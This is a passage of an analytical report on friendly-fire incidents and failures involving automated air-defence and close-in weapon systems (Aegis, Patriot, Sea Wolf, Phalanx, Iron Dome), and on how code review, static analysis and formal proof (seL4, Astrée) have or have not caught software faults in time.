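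The Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen on the evening of 21 December. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the jets to air defence. In the early hours of 22 December, as the jets returned to the carrier, the Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both.

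TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the events based on the Navy investigation released in December 2025. The first missile hit a jet serving as a tanker, just after its two crew members ejected. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion, then saw another missile turn towards them. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind their aircraft. Air Force Times adds that the Gettysburg targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

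An Aegis ship has several ways to recognise a friendly jet, and most of them were impaired that night. Crew members told investigators that the IFF equipment often showed outdated replies or failed to display replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted form of IFF. It also failed to match replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Link 16, the data link friendly aircraft use to report their position and identity automatically, had worked poorly for weeks and failed completely for about three hours that evening. The ship reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and didn't restore it until shortly before the launches, and the radar plane overhead also had radar trouble.

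The crew also changed shifts while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. Faults had recurred for weeks, but nobody had reported them properly up the chain of command, and the strike group had done little about them. Investigators attributed the mistake partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

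An example with invented numbers shows why the missing fault report mattered. Suppose an area has ten friendly jets for every enemy missile, and missiles never answer an IFF query. If the equipment displays replies from 99% of the jets, an average of 0.1 jets will appear silent for each missile, so a silent contact has a 9% chance of being friendly. If faulty equipment displays replies from only half of the jets, five will appear silent for each missile, and the chance rises to 83%. An operator who knows about the fault should therefore interpret the same symbol quite differently. But knowing about the fault would not have been enough to change the interpretation of an operator who was sure that every friendly jet had landed.

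### Who was responsible, and what was wrong with the software?

The investigators put most of the blame on the Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found it wrong given all the information available to him. They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology.

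Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigation's finding that people across the strike group, not just the ship's captain, had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us," the strike group's battle watch captain, who could have overruled the ship, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

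The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group, and that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two. The Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan the strikes and did not understand when the jets would return.

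Official accounts of the shootdown differ in how fully they cover the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to poor training, backup and cohesion and mentions no technical fault. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article lists the broken IFF. The investigation is the better source, and its conclusion includes the deficient state of the IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the shootdown.

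A Navy officer briefing reporters on the findings said that the IFF problem, which concerned how the equipment worked with other systems, was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". The officer said "we discovered" how widespread the problem was, which suggests that the Navy learned this only after the Gettysburg had fired. Another officer at the briefing said that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

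In February 2025, before the investigation came out, Station HYPO published a more troubling account, the essay *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* by Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers. Eyer wrote that the Navy had rushed the software for Aegis's command and decision element to the ship with significant known faults, and had not told the crew about them. By his account, three kinds of message could get stuck in the software: IFF replies, Link 16 identity reports, and reports from operators who recognise an aircraft by its radar emissions. He says the Navy's engineers had known about the problem with the third kind since 2021.

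Eyer writes that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before any launch and blocks the launch if a valid Mode 5 reply comes back. This rule protects a friendly jet with a working transponder only if the jet's reply reaches the part of the software that applies the rule.

If the same explanation is right, the ship's safeguards were also less independent than they seemed. Suppose IFF and Link 16 each fail to identify one friendly jet in a hundred. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail for one jet in 10,000. If half of each system's failures come from a shared software fault that stops both at once, both will fail for about one jet in 200.

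Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so his account needs some caution. The published findings confirm the problems with IFF and Link 16 identity reports, but not that engineers knowingly delivered the faults to the ship. If Eyer is right, the practice Fronzo described of telling the fleet about known defects failed in this case.

Sailors on the Gettysburg had thus foreseen part of the problem. They knew that IFF was unreliable, which was the most useful thing for a crew to know when deciding whether to fire. No one needed access to the code to give this warning. It could have led the captain to demand another form of identification before firing, but it did not reach the operators who needed it.

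### Success and failure in the Red Sea

One shootdown does not make a weapon generally unpredictable. A Navy officer told TWZ that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to a chart in the investigation cited by Air Force Times. On the night of the shootdown alone, the Truman's strike group destroyed two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to an official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

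Some of the weapons in the 200 attempts may have missed without anyone firing at them, and aircraft may have shot down others, so 200 is not a count of successful Aegis engagements. It still gives a rough scale. If Aegis ships had correctly engaged 200 threats, the two launches at friendly jets would make up about 1% of the total; with only 50 correct engagements, they would make up about 4%. Either figure is much lower than Patriot's two wrong launches out of 11 in 2003, although Aegis ships faced a different mix of threats. Calculating a true error rate would also require the number of friendly flights that the ships correctly left alone.

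The errors were clustered, which the average does not show. The strike group destroyed four real threats that night, so the two launches at friendly jets made up a third of its six known engagements. The Gettysburg's crew fired both missiles within about a minute, with the same mistaken beliefs and faulty equipment. The formula for judging a clean test record assumes independent trials, which these two launches were not.

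The successes therefore gave other captains good reason to trust Aegis against an incoming missile when the ship's systems were working, but gave Captain Hodges much less reason to trust it when IFF was failing and friendly jets were flying towards the carrier.

### Why corrections do not add up to a finished system

Patriot and Aegis both keep changing before testers can finish evaluating them. The Navy has divided one generation of Aegis software, ACB 16, into several releases, and DOT&E's annual reports show how the expected end of ACB 16's operational testing has changed.

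| DOT&E report for fiscal year | Expected end of ACB 16 testing |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Fiscal 2024 |
| 2023 | Late 2024 |
| 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
| 2025 | Fiscal 2027 |

Part of the delay came from new work, since the Navy planned five releases in 2024 and six a year later. In 2022 DOT&E reported that the Navy also intended to put one release, CP 22-1, on ships before operational testing was complete. The next year, DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* repeated a warning that the programme still had no approved master plan for its tests. DOT&E approved one in September 2024, three months before the Gettysburg fired.

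DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* report for fiscal 2024 found too little data to judge how effective this generation of Aegis was in combat, and noted recurring concerns about the stability of the display and radar software. The fiscal 2025 report rated CP 22-1 "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability.

These reports show that the Pentagon's test office could not yet say how well the software would work in combat. They did not forecast the shootdown. They do not identify the release that the Gettysburg carried, and the concerns they make public are about the display and radar, not IFF. In March 2025 the Navy tested USS Chosin, a cruiser that had completed the same modernisation programme a year after the Gettysburg. The exercise exposed performance problems in both Aegis and the network when the Chosin and a destroyer tracked targets together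 over CEC.

Connections between systems multiply the cases that need testing. Suppose two ships can each run any of six Aegis releases, which gives 21 pairings, counting pairs with the same release. If the fighters and the radar plane can each run any of three versions of their data-link software, there are 189 combinations. A seventh Aegis release raises the total to 252. Many of these combinations will never occur at sea, but those that do may each handle an identity report differently, even if every ship and aircraft has passed its own tests.

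Corrections to IFF had raised this problem years earlier. Engineers released new software to fix faults found in operational tests of Mode 5, and DOT&E pointed out that the fixes needed testing with both existing and planned systems. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, from 2014, said that Patriot and Aegis would have to take part in further joint tests. In 2015 the Navy deployed a new way for ships and aircraft to share fire-control data, and DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization* described its effectiveness under realistic conditions as "undetermined".

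If the Navy froze the software until every combination had passed its tests, ships would face new missiles and drones with old defences, and known faults would remain for longer. One of the officers who briefed reporters praised contractors for correcting Aegis software quickly during the Red Sea fighting. But a quick correction also makes some earlier test results out of date. The changes that prepared Patriot for Scuds apparently left its computer converting the same clock time in two different ways.

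New threats can change the meaning of a rule even if nobody edits the code. Eyer explains that when missiles are approaching, ships must destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under that order, a missing IFF reply carries more weight than it otherwise would. In the Red Sea, the anti-ship missiles and the returning jets were also heading for the same carrier. A test in which all friendly aircraft answer and only the targets approach would miss the hardest part of the problem.

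### Kuwait and Bahrain, 2026

The evidence available in March 2026 does not support adding two incidents from that month to this record. On 2 March, local time, three American F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait during fighting with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the American command for the region, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that an investigation was under way. The phrase could include fighters as well as missile batteries, but a ground battery was rumoured to be responsible.

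Two days later the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), TWZ could not independently confirm this but found it plausible, because the crews' survival and the visible damage to one jet suggested small air-to-air missiles.

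Some commentators had already discussed Patriot's possible role. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* considered why Patriot's program might have mistaken an F-15 for a ballistic missile. If the Journal's sources are right, Patriot software played no part in the decision, so such a mistake cannot explain the incident.

A Patriot interceptor was probably involved in an explosion over Bahrain's Mahazza neighbourhood on 9 March that injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, arms-control researchers Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) traced the interceptor to an American-operated battery. A video shows it flying at about 240 metres before it disappears behind a building. A flash follows 1.3 seconds later, when it would have been roughly above the damaged houses. The researchers concluded with moderate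 to high confidence that an American-operated interceptor was passing over the neighbourhood at the time of the explosion. They found no crater or drone debris, and thought it most likely that the interceptor itself had exploded at low altitude and caused most of the damage.

Why it flew there is less clear. Lewis and his colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the battery fired two interceptors at one target and the second malfunctioned. Bahraini authorities first blamed an Iranian drone alone, and later said the interceptor had hit a drone. The researchers also consider it possible that the battery fired at a false radar return, or that the interceptor missed a drone, which then exploded over the houses.

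Only the false radar return would resemble the Patriot failures of 2003. A malfunctioning interceptor would be a problem with the missile, and a hit on a real drone would raise the question of whether anyone should fire so low over a town. Video and damage patterns can show where the interceptor went, but investigators would need the battery's recordings to learn what its computer had classified and what its operators saw.

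## How have other rule-based weapons behaved in service?

Patriot and Aegis monitor large areas of crowded sky and exchange data with many other units. Many other rule-based weapons have much simpler tasks. A ship's close-in gun defends its own ship for a few seconds, and an anti-radiation missile flies towards a radio signal. If written rules make any weapon predictable, they should make these simpler weapons predictable.

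Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that rule-based weapons behave predictably. In his view, they follow a few clear parameters, and a soldier who knows when a weapon works and when it doesn't does not need an explanation for each decision. Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, bases his argument on how the weapons work, not on combat results. The documented cases partly support him, although several of the best-known failures had little to do with the weapons' rules.

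### Sea Wolf off Pebble Island, 1982

The Royal Navy developed Sea Wolf, a short-range missile system, to protect ships from Soviet anti-ship missiles. U.S. Naval Institute's *Weapons Systems* (1977), published five years before the Falklands War, describes how a computer ranks the threats and assigns a tracking radar to the most important one. Edwards's *Seawolf Sitrep* adds that the system assesses how fast each target is closing and how near to the ship it will pass. In Marconi Radar History's *The Falklands Story*, engineers who worked on Sea Wolf recall that everything up to firing was automatic and that a person could only abort. In trials, the system tracked 4.5-inch shells and often destroyed them in flight.

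On 25 May 1982 the frigate Broadsword, which carried Sea Wolf, and the destroyer Coventry were off Pebble Island to intercept Argentine jets. Two pairs of Skyhawks attacked late in the day. According to the Royal Navy (2021), neither ship could get a missile lock on the first pair, which were flying low over the sea. One of their bombs bounced off the water and passed through Broadsword's flight deck without exploding. Sea Wolf locked on to the second pair, but Broadsword could not fire for fear of hitting Coventry, which had crossed its line of sight (HMS Coventry's *25th May 1982*), and the jets' bombs sank Coventry.

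The Royal Navy's account does not support the popular explanation for the missing lock, that two jets flying close together confused the computer. Edwards, a naval engineer, does describe a simpler weakness against closely spaced threats. Each tracker can handle only one target at a time, and Broadsword had two trackers.

The jets' low height may have mattered more. When a target flies close to the sea, a radar receives both its echo and a reflection of that echo from the water, as if a second aircraft were flying below the surface. This effect is called multipath. For a jet 15 metres up and 3 kilometres away, the two echoes are only about 0.6° apart. Edwards gives the beam width of radars like Sea Wolf's as 2° to 3°, so the tracker would receive both at once. A sailor therefore had to track very low targets by hand on a television picture, which worked only in good visibility.

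The Navy knew about this limit. Studies completed in 1978 recommended replacing the television with a second radar with a beam about a quarter as wide. Engineers test-fired Sea Wolf with such radars between 1979 and 1981, but the first set for a ship was not due until September 1984. On the three grades used for warnings, the difficulty with low targets had been foreseen and given a workaround, but it was not fully corrected until after the war.

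The ships' officers had expected Sea Wolf to do better. HMS Coventry's *25th May 1982* reports that they held off the Sea Harrier fighters because those aboard Broadsword were confident that Sea Wolf could deal with the raid. Users' predictions before an engagement are rarely recorded, and this one was wrong. Broadsword's crew had also seen how hard it was to get enough warning. In a report reproduced as HMS Broadsword's *The Commander in Chief Fleet*, the ship's captain wrote that jets in the Falkland Sound fighting came low over the hills from many directions, and that lookouts were vital if the ship was to engage them at all.

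People could have foreseen the blocked shot without reading Sea Wolf's code, because the system steers its missile along the line from the tracker to the target, and another ship on that line would be in the way. The sources contain evidence of radar limits, misplaced confidence and bad positioning, but not of a fault in Sea Wolf's decision rules.

### Phalanx on the Jarrett and the Yugiri

Phalanx is an automatic 20 mm gun with its own radar. It is a warship's last defence, firing 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles about a mile away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships*. Wood writes that such close-in weapons assess threats mainly by speed and heading. A missile flying at 605 knots covers the last mile in about five seconds, enough time for the gun to fire about 260 rounds. A crew that checked each target first would lose most of that time.

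On 25 February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait when the Missouri released chaff, a cloud of thin metal strips that distracts radar-guided missiles. The Jarrett's Phalanx gun was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through a thin upper bulkhead, but nobody was hurt.

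The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* places the burst during a real attack that morning, when Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, places it during a false alarm that afternoon. In this account, a British destroyer warned the other ships of a missile after seeing smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Parken's version is more convincing because Parken distinguishes two alarms in footage from inside the Missouri and names different escorts for each.

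The Department of Defense writes that the Jarrett's gun "malfunctioned" but gives no cause. Chaff drifts roughly with the wind, so a rule based on speed should reject it. Either the radar measured the cloud wrongly, the equipment failed, or the rule accepted more than it should have. The published accounts don't establish which. If the rule was too broad, that would be a requirements error, since crews in a formation can expect a neighbour's chaff. The accounts do show that a ship launched the chaff after people mistook smoke for a missile launch, and that the Jarrett's crew had already set the gun to fire by itself.

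The cause is clearer in the case of the Yugiri, a Japanese destroyer. On 4 June 1996, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, its Phalanx gun shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for the crew's gunnery practice. Both airmen ejected and survived. A Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem (The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter*, 1996), but the Japanese inquiry found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early and that the captain had failed to notice (The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, 1996). Japan's naval chief also ruled out mechanical failure (Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues*).

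The rule could hardly have prevented this mistake. An aircraft and the target it tows have the same speed and almost the same heading, so a rule based on speed and heading cannot distinguish them. The crew had to do so by timing their order. Newdick (2021), in *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, reports that American officials put the cable's length at about 2.5 miles and a Japanese official put it at 100 metres. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the target would have followed about 23 seconds behind on the longer cable and just over half a second behind on the shorter one. Anyone who knew the rule could have foreseen that an early order would endanger the aircraft.

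### Iron Dome and the machine guns

Israel built Iron Dome to shoot down short-range rockets and first used it in 2011. Its software calculates where each rocket will land. The system can launch an interceptor at a rocket headed for a town, but it lets rockets headed for open ground fall.

Late on 25 March 2018, during a Hamas military exercise in Gaza, Iron Dome batteries fired at machine-gun bullets. The system had misidentified them as rockets heading towards the Israeli community of Zikim. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reported that about 20 interceptors were fired, while Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reported ten. Each interceptor cost about $50,000.

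Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, denied any human or technical error. The air force had deliberately raised Iron Dome's sensitivity because Palestinians planned demonstrations in the following weeks. The battery commander had five seconds to decide, and Haimovich thought the decision to fire was right. Zitun reports in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* that an air force inquiry attributed the salvo to risk aversion.

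Haimovich's defence is reasonable where the code is concerned. A calculation with an invented figure shows why an air force might choose such a setting. Suppose a rocket that hits a town does $5 million of harm and an interceptor always works. Firing a $50,000 interceptor is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the object is a real rocket exceeds 1%. An air force that fired at every object just above that level would waste almost 99 of every 100 interceptors and still have chosen sensibly.

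The air force had therefore foreseen more false alarms, and Haimovich spoke of a constant tension between sensitivity and needless launches, but nothing suggests that anyone had foreseen this one. Besides the cost of the interceptors, the false alarm set off sirens that sent thousands of people to shelters and led Israeli tanks to shell two Hamas positions, although no rocket had been fired.

This case also qualifies Wood's assumption that armed forces acting in good faith will set AI-enabled weapons conservatively, accepting more missed targets in return for fewer wrong ones. Iron Dome's operators did the opposite, because they considered a missed rocket much worse than a wasted interceptor. The people who set Patriot's "very broad" criteria for anti-radiation missiles made a similar choice, but Patriot's false targets included crewed aircraft.

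| Incident | Immediate cause | Fault in the rules? | Known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadsword, first attack | No missile lock on low jets | None shown | Difficulty with low targets, by 1978 |
| Broadsword, second attack | Coventry in the line of fire | No | Evident from the guidance method |
| Jarrett | Gun locked on to chaff | Possible | No published warning |
| Yugiri | Order to fire given too early | No | Evident from the rule and the tow |
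| Iron Dome, 2018 | Sensitivity raised on purpose | In the settings | More false alarms, but not this kind |

### Weapons that did what their users expected

Other evidence from the same day off Kuwait also favours Phalanx. During the real attack in the morning, one Silkworm fell into the sea and the other flew towards the Missouri. The Missouri's crew switched its four Phalanx guns to automatic, and none fired. The Jarrett's gun did not fire either, because the missile was out of its range. HMS Gloucester shot the Silkworm down with Sea Dart, a longer-range missile. Parken describes this as the first time a ship's missile intercepted another missile in combat.

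Five automatic guns therefore held their fire while friendly warships manoeuvred around them and several kinds of decoy were in the air. A commander would have expected this from a weapon meant to engage missiles in the last mile of their approach. However, the evidence comes from a single morning, and it does not show whether the guns would have hit the missile if it had come closer.

Anti-radiation missiles need only one kind of input, a radio signal that matches those sent by a radar station or, as Wood adds, a jammer. If planners know where the enemy's radars are and what their signals look like, they can predict quite precisely what the missile will do. They can also foresee a common failure, in which the radar crew switches off the transmitter.

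In 2003, an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot battery. The missile's targeting rule did not take into account who owned the radar. The missile worked as its designers intended, but the result surprised the pilot.

The best figures for ordinary use come from Iron Dome. Binnie (2019) reports that militants in Gaza launched 690 rockets in 48 hours in May 2019, that Iron Dome intercepted 240, and that the Israeli military put the success rate against rockets fired at urban areas at 86%. If that rate counts the 240 interceptions as the successes, about 279 rockets threatened urban areas, about 39 of those got through, and the remaining 411 of the 690 (60%) did not need an interceptor. CSIS's *IDF Deploys Additional Iron Dome Defenses* (2018) quotes a newspaper's count from a weekend in July 2018 that shows a similar pattern, with 37 interceptions and 73 projectiles that fell on open ground.

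An Israeli commander could therefore expect the system to ignore harmless rockets and stop most of the others. The percentage does not show why the remaining 39 got through. The interceptors may have missed, or the software may have wrongly predicted that some rockets would land in fields, and only the software's error would count against the rules.

### When simple rules are enough

These better-behaved weapons have few inputs. A person can plot speed against heading and mark the region in which a gun will fire. Patriot's software also used IFF replies, and Aegis combined tracks from several ships, so their operators could not have drawn such a plot.

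Their engagements are also short. In five seconds, a gun's computer has little time to build up a clock error like the one at Dhahran, or to change a track's number while a sailor is still using the old one. Earlier operation can still affect an engagement, however, because a crew may leave the gun switched on for days beforehand.

How often an automatic gun fires at something harmless depends heavily on how many harmless objects come within range while it is switched on. Suppose a gun's rule wrongly accepts one harmless object in 10,000. In a busy strait, where 500 harmless objects pass within range every day, a gun that is always on will fire at one of them about every 20 days. If the same gun, running the same software, is in open ocean, and its crew switches it to automatic for one hour a week, during which one harmless object appears, it will make this mistake about once in 190 years.

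Commanders therefore get much of this predictability by limiting where and when they switch a weapon on. But somebody must then recognise an attack early enough to lift the limits. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put the ship's Phalanx gun into standby mode at about the time the pilot was launching the second missile. The gun did not fire, which was predictable because it does not fire automatically in standby mode.

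Wood argues that predictability should be judged by whether we can say what a weapon will do given various inputs. Close-in guns and anti-radiation missiles do well by that standard. But predicting what a weapon will do in service also requires knowing which inputs it will receive. The Jarrett's crew could have known every threshold in their gun's computer without knowing that a British lookout would mistake smoke for a missile and that the Missouri would respond with chaff.

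### What the published record leaves out

Known incidents are mostly failures, because a failure that kills someone or damages a ship usually leads to an inquiry, while a six-month voyage in which the gun never fires produces no report that anyone would publish. Anyone who relies on known incidents may therefore greatly overestimate how often these weapons go wrong.

Secrecy can bias the record in the other direction. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, the US Navy's own history of the ship, describes the Silkworm attack down to the missile's height above the water but leaves out the burst that hit the Missouri. The Department of Defense described the burst in a study of which soldiers and sailors might have been exposed to depleted uranium, because Phalanx ammunition can contain that metal. The Department might not have published this account if the gun had used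 only tungsten ammunition.

Britain released its records slowly. In 1984 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the ministry did not normally publish board of inquiry reports (Hansard, 1984). Broadsword's two-page signal on the loss of Coventry remained classified until June 2017, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands*. The public learned only in 1986 that a British destroyer had probably shot down a British army helicopter with a Sea Dart during the Falklands War, killing four men. The Los Angeles Times' *Friendly Fire Apparently Downed British Copter* reports that a warning from a control unit had not reached the ship.

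Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate without the number of uses. Suppose the public knows of three wrong engagements by a weapon. If it has faced 1,000 situations in which it could have fired wrongly, the rate is 0.3%, and if it has faced 100,000, the rate is 0.003%. If armed forces have published only three failures out of ten, the rate over 1,000 situations is 1%, more than 300 times the lowest estimate.

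What counts as a use is also unclear. Launches are the easiest to count, but a weapon's logic is also applied when it correctly rejects an airliner as a target, and usually nobody records that. Hours in automatic mode would measure exposure better, but an hour in the Strait of Hormuz contains many more chances for error than an hour in mid-ocean.

Israel publishes more data than most countries, but its data still has gaps. In May 2021 its military reported that militants had launched 4,070 rockets in ten days, of which 610 fell inside Gaza, and claimed a 90% success rate for Iron Dome. Janes noted that the military did not say how many rockets the system had intercepted. At that rate, about 115 rockets got through if a third of the 3,460 that left Gaza threatened towns, and about 173 if half did. Neither figure would include interceptors fired at things that were not rockets.

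## When has inspecting or proving code given warning in time?

The public record contains no clear case of anyone finding one of the Patriot or Aegis faults by reading the code before the fault did harm. Either inspection works poorly on such software, or nobody inspected it for the right things. Engineers have checked some other programs much more thoroughly, including software for nuclear weapons, an unmanned military helicopter and Airbus airliners, and the results help show which explanation is right.

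### Four ways to inspect a program

In a code review, people who did not write a program read it and compare it with its specification. They can spot a wrong constant, a forgotten case, or a routine that the programmers called in some places but not in others, as happened with Patriot's clock conversion. But nobody can follow every path through a million lines of code, and reviewers usually assume that the specification is correct.

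Static analysis automates part of this work by searching the code for certain classes of error without running it. For example, if a program calculates 1/X and X can be anything from 0 to 10, the analyser detects that X could be zero and raises an alarm. A "sound" analyser covers every value that could occur, so if it raises no alarm, errors of that class cannot happen as long as its assumptions hold. It may also cover values that never occur in practice, which can cause false alarms.

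For a formal proof, engineers write the specification in a mathematical language and construct an argument that the program meets it for every possible input. A computer checks each step. A proof can therefore cover trillions of cases that testers can only sample.

In hazard analysis, analysts start from a possible accident and work out what could lead to it. For the invented anti-radiation rule, they might start from "the battery shoots down a friendly jet". For that to happen, the software must misclassify the jet, IFF must fail and the operator must not step in. They would then ask which friendly jets could meet all four of the rule's conditions. This can expose a missing requirement, which checking the code against the specification cannot do, but only if somebody thinks of the situation.

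### Independent checks on nuclear weapon software

The US Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) sets rules for inspecting software that could help arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon. Its strictest procedure is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. The checkers must come from a different company or government organisation than the developers, with separate management and funding. They read the source code, write their own safety requirements, and look for sabotage and unintended actions as well as ordinary mistakes. They must not share their methods with the developers. Finally, they compile the program themselves and compare it bit for bit with the delivered version, so that nobody can swap in a different program unnoticed.

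One of the rules addresses the kind of mistake behind the Dhahran failure. When developers modify certified software, the cross-check team must analyse every component that interfaces with it, not just the changed lines. Under that rule, a Patriot reviewer would have had a reason to look at every place where the program used clock time.

It is much harder to say what the cross-checks have caught, because the manual contains procedures but no results, and the Pentagon blacked out the findings in the public version of the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Aircraft Monitor and Control System's Nuclear Certification* (2021). The DoD Inspector General's later *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024), which covered three aircraft that carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb, reports that F-35 officials had trouble interpreting the rules on the checkers' independence. Defense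 Mirror's *DoD Inspector General's Office Evaluates U.S.A.F.'s Nuclear Design Certification* adds that the Air Force had met the certification requirements, but that the inspector general thought unclear guidance could lead it to certify an aircraft wrongly.

The War on the Rocks commentary *When the world's at stake* argues that nobody can check every line of nuclear software and every combination of states. That is true of reading and testing, but the cross-check team only needs to know whether the software could send an arming or launch signal without authorisation, and it can trace every path to that signal inside the machine. A team checking whether Patriot could fire at a friendly jet would also need to know how friendly jets fly.

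The US Navy founded its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board in 1967, and the board set up specialist panels in the late 1980s, according to slides from a conference of NDIA, a defence industry association. One of the panels reviews software. Under a Department of Defense manual, the services' boards are to carry out one joint review of any weapon that several services share. Even when a review finds a hazard, officials can accept the remaining risk and let the weapon proceed. In one version of the Navy's scheme, a programme manager could accept a medium risk alone, while a high risk needed the approval of the service's acquisition executive. The Navy has explained how it organises the panels but has published little about the faults they found.

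### An attack on a helicopter

The best-documented success comes from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2013 DARPA hired professional attackers to break into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. They gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) recounts that Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

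The warning thus came from a test, and formal proof helped provide the remedy. The rebuilt helicopter used seL4, a microkernel, which is a small program that controls other programs' access to the computer's memory and their communication with one another. Researchers had proved that seL4's code meets its specification and that a program running on seL4 cannot change data without permission. Boeing's engineers, most of whom were not proof specialists, split the mission computer's software into separate partitions on top of seL4.

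The attackers then had six weeks to break in again and failed. DARPA next gave them control of the partition that ran the camera. They had all the code and documentation but could not get out of that partition. The team repeated the attack in flight in February 2017, with people aboard, and the helicopter kept flying normally.

DARPA claims too much when it writes that a proof of this kind "implies someone cannot hack it". Klein and colleagues say that most of the helicopter's software was not built on mathematical models, and that they had no proof of the whole system's security. The camera partition ran ordinary Linux, which they expected to have vulnerabilities. An attacker who took it over could still have sent false data to the mission software. False data can be enough to cause a wrong launch in an air defence system, as the false tracks over Kuwait showed.

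Proofs have also taken a lot of work. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the original effort at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. At that rate, proving a program of a million lines, roughly the size of Patriot's in 1991, would take about 1,300 person-years. Heiser also says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If the specification grew in proportion to the code, the estimate would rise to about 150,000 person-years, although dividing the program into modules could reduce that considerably.

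These estimates are probably too high for today's tools. The share of Arm computer platforms with a verified version of seL4 rose from 13% to 90% in a year, according to a talk at the seL4 Summit (2025). Speakers at the seL4 Summit (2026) reported that AI was making formal methods much easier to use, and that AI code analysis had begun to uncover critical vulnerabilities by early 2026. seL4's proofs still cover only computers using a single processor core, and they assume that the hardware works correctly. Heiser expects the proof of the version for mixed real-time systems in 2027.

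Even if proofs took less work, someone would still have to decide what to prove. In a simulation, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified mission software for a group of surveillance drones on the seL4 kernel. The kernel controlled every input and output, but this could not improve the mission software's decisions. Anjana Rajan, a keynote speaker at the 2026 summit, warned that each component may behave exactly as proven "while the system as a whole remains unpredictable".

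### Static analysis at Airbus

Airbus wanted to rule out run-time errors in its flight control software. These include dividing by zero and producing a number too large for its storage space, the error that destroyed the first Ariane 5. In November 2003 a static analyser called Astrée took 80 minutes to prove that the A340's main flight control program, with 132,000 lines of code, contained no such errors. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that Airbus was also using the tool on the A380's flight controls by the end of 2004, a few months before that aircraft's first flight.

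*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, describes removing false alarms from the analysis of a program of about 200,000 lines. The first analysis produced 467 alarms, and better settings reduced them to 327. Many of these came from one function, which divided by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. Neighbouring entries always differ, but the analysis had not established this. Once the engineers set the analyser to treat each position in the table separately, only 11 alarms remained, and they eventually removed every false one.

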